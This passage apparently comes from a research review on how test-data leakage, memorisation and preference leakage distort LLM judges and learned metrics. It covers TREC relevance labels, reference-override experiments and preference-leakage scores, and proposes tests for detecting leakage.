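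The clearest warnings come from research on search engines. TREC, a long-running series of search competitions, publishes queries, documents and human labels for how relevant each document is to a query. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn that an LLM that has memorised such labels will seem to agree with people more than it does. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) raises the same concern and leaves a rigorous audit to future work.

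Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, acknowledge that their judges may have seen the TREC collections, but their results show no obvious sign of leakage. They ranked search systems using relevance labels from Llama 3 8B and compared the ranking with one based on human labels. Kendall's tau was 0.87 for the 2019 and 2020 collections and 0.95 for the 2023 collection, which the model was least likely to have seen. Memorised labels should have helped more with the older collections. But the collections have different queries and systems, so the newest may have been easier.

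In the 2023 collection, Llama's label matched the human one for only 39% of 4,412 query-passage pairs, so it can hardly have been repeating memorised labels there. When the two labels differed by at least two levels on the four-level scale, Llama's was too lenient in 92% of cases. Llama still ranked the systems almost perfectly, so the ranking did not reveal its strong tendency to be lenient about individual passages.

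*LLM Judges as Raters* tested directly whether 11 judges had memorised essays from two public collections. The study gave each judge the first 150 words of essays and compared its continuations with the real ones. As a control, it did the same with new, machine-written essays that no judge could have seen. None of the 22 combinations of judge and collection exceeded the threshold for memorisation, set at three standard deviations above the control.

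This result is reassuring but not conclusive. A model may have memorised an essay without being able to continue it word for word, and the paper describes such checks as weak. The check also covered only the text of the essays, not the human grades, which would help a judge more if memorised.

### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge's stored knowledge can affect its grades even when the prompt contains a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this with 13 judges and questions from four public datasets. For each question, the researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and prepared two answers, one matching the correct reference and one matching the wrong one.

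For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference answer is Shere Khan and the replacement is Bing Russell. The judge is supposed to grade answers against the reference it receives, so when given the replacement it should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

Some replacements were random answers of the same type from the same dataset, and others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The team kept only replacements that conflicted with the judges' knowledge. For most judges, the largest drops came from random replacements in SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows four judges' results for random replacements in SciQ.

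| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with wrong reference | Accepted the answer matching the wrong reference | Rejected the true answer, as instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

As a judge, GPT-4o was mostly too strict, rejecting 86% of the answers that matched the wrong reference. Qwen 2.5 72B also made the opposite mistake, accepting 77% of the true answers although they contradicted the reference. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, and its accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every dataset.

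Larger models in the same family did not consistently do better. But a version of Qwen 3 30B designed to reason before answering lost 14 points on the SciQ questions, while the ordinary version lost 49. Together with GPT-5's results, this suggests that the problem is much smaller for some newer judges.

Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its drop on these questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. In the *Jungle Book* example, the judge reasoned that the correct answer should be Shere Khan and marked "Bing Russell" wrong.

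The paper attributes these failures to stored knowledge. Two results support this explanation. Judges did worse when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and they did better on facts that change quickly, which they are less likely to know well. But GPT-4o dropped only 22.0 points on the science questions when the replacements were plausible, so some of the failures may have occurred because the random replacements were absurd.

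Another result suggests that not every conflict with a judge's own answer disrupts its grading. The team took questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the replacement. The judges were about equally accurate with either reference, even though the original conflicted with their own answers. A conflict may therefore matter only when the judge is confident or the reference looks absurd. Some of these conflicts were also slight, such as "secularism" instead of "separationism".

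The experiment is good evidence that many judges grade partly by what they learned in training, but it doesn't show that they had memorised the test items. GPT-4o could have learned about Shere Khan from the book or an encyclopedia without being trained on the dataset. To separate general knowledge from memorised test items, researchers would need two sets of equally well-known facts, only one of which had appeared in a published test.

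Stored knowledge can make a judge more or less accurate. If a reference wrongly gives August 5 as the date of the Declaration of Independence, a judge that overrules it is factually correct. But if a fact has changed since the judge was trained, the judge may reject a correct new answer even when given the new reference.

### Memorised text without memorised labels

Having seen the test texts does not always help a model. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label texts from six datasets of toxic language. To measure memorisation, they gave each model the first 40% of a text and compared its continuation with the real ending. They measured similarity in three ways, one based on matching words and two on meaning.

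Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, memorisation by the word-based measure had a correlation of −0.80 with accuracy, mostly because of differences between the datasets rather than harm from memorisation. For example, models could reproduce relatively many of the comments in the Jigsaw dataset, which was also hard to label. When Casanova and colleagues controlled for the dataset, in effect comparing models on the same data, the correlation shrank to −0.19. With the same control, the correlations for the other two measures were −0.15 and −0.16.

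A model's understanding of the task was a better predictor of its accuracy. The team asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. With the same control, this similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62).

These results fit those of Kocyigit and colleagues, whose models gained little from seeing source sentences without their translations. A model that remembers a comment doesn't necessarily know how people labelled it. The study by Casanova and colleagues is therefore evidence against assuming that every leak raises accuracy. However, they measured only memory of the texts, so they didn't test whether memorised labels are harmless. Their data are also correlational and come mostly from toxicity labelling, which is quite different from checking facts.

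### Metrics that trained on the test ratings

Learned metrics such as COMET are trained on human ratings, so they risk memorising those ratings. Dietz and colleagues accept training an evaluator on human labels as legitimate, but a problem arises when researchers test it on the same collection.

The effect on the measured penalty for a subtle error could be large. A metric that can't reliably detect a wrong date may deduct only 9 points where people deduct 30. If it has memorised the human rating, it deducts all 30 and U is zero. The test would then show perfect severity, although the metric still can't reliably detect a wrong date in a new translation.

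This is an extreme case, and Dietz and colleagues don't measure how often anything like it happens. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping training and test data separate. Farzi and Dietz, for instance, set the cut-offs for one version of their judge on a separate development set. It is safer to split the data by source sentence than by individual translation. Otherwise a metric may be trained on one translation of a sentence and tested on another that contains the same error.

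Even when training and test data are separate, a metric can learn patterns specific to one benchmark, as Oh and Hwang's retrained version of CLIPScore may have done. Testing such a metric on a different benchmark would better show how it handles ordinary text.

### Judges related to a system's training data

A judge can favour a system even when no test data has leaked. Developers often use a strong LLM to write training examples for a smaller model, called the student, and then use the same LLM to judge the student's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges tend to favour students trained on their examples. Self-preference therefore extends from a model's own text to text by models that imitate it.

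Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge can be related to the model that generated the training examples. They may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or they may belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT. The main experiment tested the first case.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used versions not yet trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have included text by other LLMs. The judges then compared the trained models' answers in pairs on two common benchmarks.

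Let WR(i, j) be the percentage of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge. The average of its results with the two judges is

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

The preference leakage score is then

PLS(i, j) = ½ × {[WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i)}

For example, if each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%. If both judges prefer the same student by the same margin, the score is zero.

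| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The highest score, 37.1%, is a large effect. If the two students were evenly matched on average, each would win about 69% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 31% of those judged by the other's. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no bias towards their own students when compared with each other. Using the same model as teacher and judge is therefore a risk, though the bias doesn't appear with every pair of models.

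The bias grew with the share of the student's training data that came from its teacher, and it was strongest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features, such as format. The main experiment had no human verdicts, so it shows that the judges' disagreements favoured their own students, but not which judge was more accurate.

This bias probably affects rankings of systems more than the detection of factual errors. Li and colleagues found it mainly on subjective questions and criteria. Like any fixed bonus for style, it would also leave U unchanged, but it could lead a judge to prefer a wrong answer from its own student to a correct answer from another model.

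A judge can distort rankings even more when a system uses that judge to choose its output. Dietz and colleagues reordered the results of 60 search systems with an LLM judge and then scored them with the same judge. The judge's ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.63 with the human ranking, down from 0.84 before the reordering.

### Tests for leakage

The simplest test for memorisation is to use text written after the judge's training data ends. If the judge catches far fewer errors in new text than in old, it may have memorised some of the old test. But it may also do worse because it knows less about recent events, or because the new items are harder. Companies also sometimes update models without notice, so researchers can't always be sure when the training data ends.

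Comparing two judges can remove some of this uncertainty. Let A be the accuracy of the judge under suspicion and A₀ the accuracy of a judge that has seen neither the old nor the new items. An estimate of the advantage from leakage is

L = [A(old) − A(new)] − [A₀(old) − A₀(new)]

Suppose the suspected judge catches 80% of errors in old items and 65% in new ones, while the other judge catches 60% and 55%. The new items seem to be about 5 points harder, so leakage would account for 10 of the 15 points that the suspected judge lost. This estimate fails if the harder items affect the two judges differently. For example, a very weak judge may do badly on both sets, which would hide the difference in difficulty. Kocyigit and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their models differed only in whether they had been trained on the test, but researchers can rarely arrange that for a commercial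 judge.

Researchers can also compare one judge's performance on old and new items of equal difficulty. People should rate the difficulty, ideally without knowing which items are old. If researchers instead match items by how well current models do on them, memorised items will look easy. Researchers will then pair these with new items that really are easy, and the comparison will not show the effect of the leak.

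Researchers can also change the names and dates in an old test. For the board meeting, they might change Tuesday to Wednesday in the minutes and in the correct summary, then plant "Tuesday" as the error. A judge that relies on its memory of the original would accept the error and reject the correct summary.

Changing a fact in the source is a poor test for leakage when the fact is famous. If researchers move the Declaration of Independence to July 9, a judge may reject that date because it has learned the real one, even if it has never seen the benchmark. *Judging Against the Reference* shows how often judges can reject altered facts in this way. Obscure or invented facts are safer. Researchers also have to change every mention of the fact, since a leftover "Fourth of July" would hint at the original date.

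Private references prevent direct leakage as long as they stay private, but Dietz and colleagues point out that an LLM may be able to guess them. If a question asks whom the United States won its independence from, keeping the answer "Great Britain" secret doesn't help, because a model can easily supply it. Researchers can check for this by asking a model to predict the private answers or by measuring the probability it assigns to them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation keep some test topics hidden and that researchers regularly collect human labels for new topics.

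Keeping test data private also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Reiter notes that published test data made studies easier to replicate. Outsiders can't correct errors in a reference they can't see, and a judge whose correct verdict conflicts with that reference will seem inaccurate.
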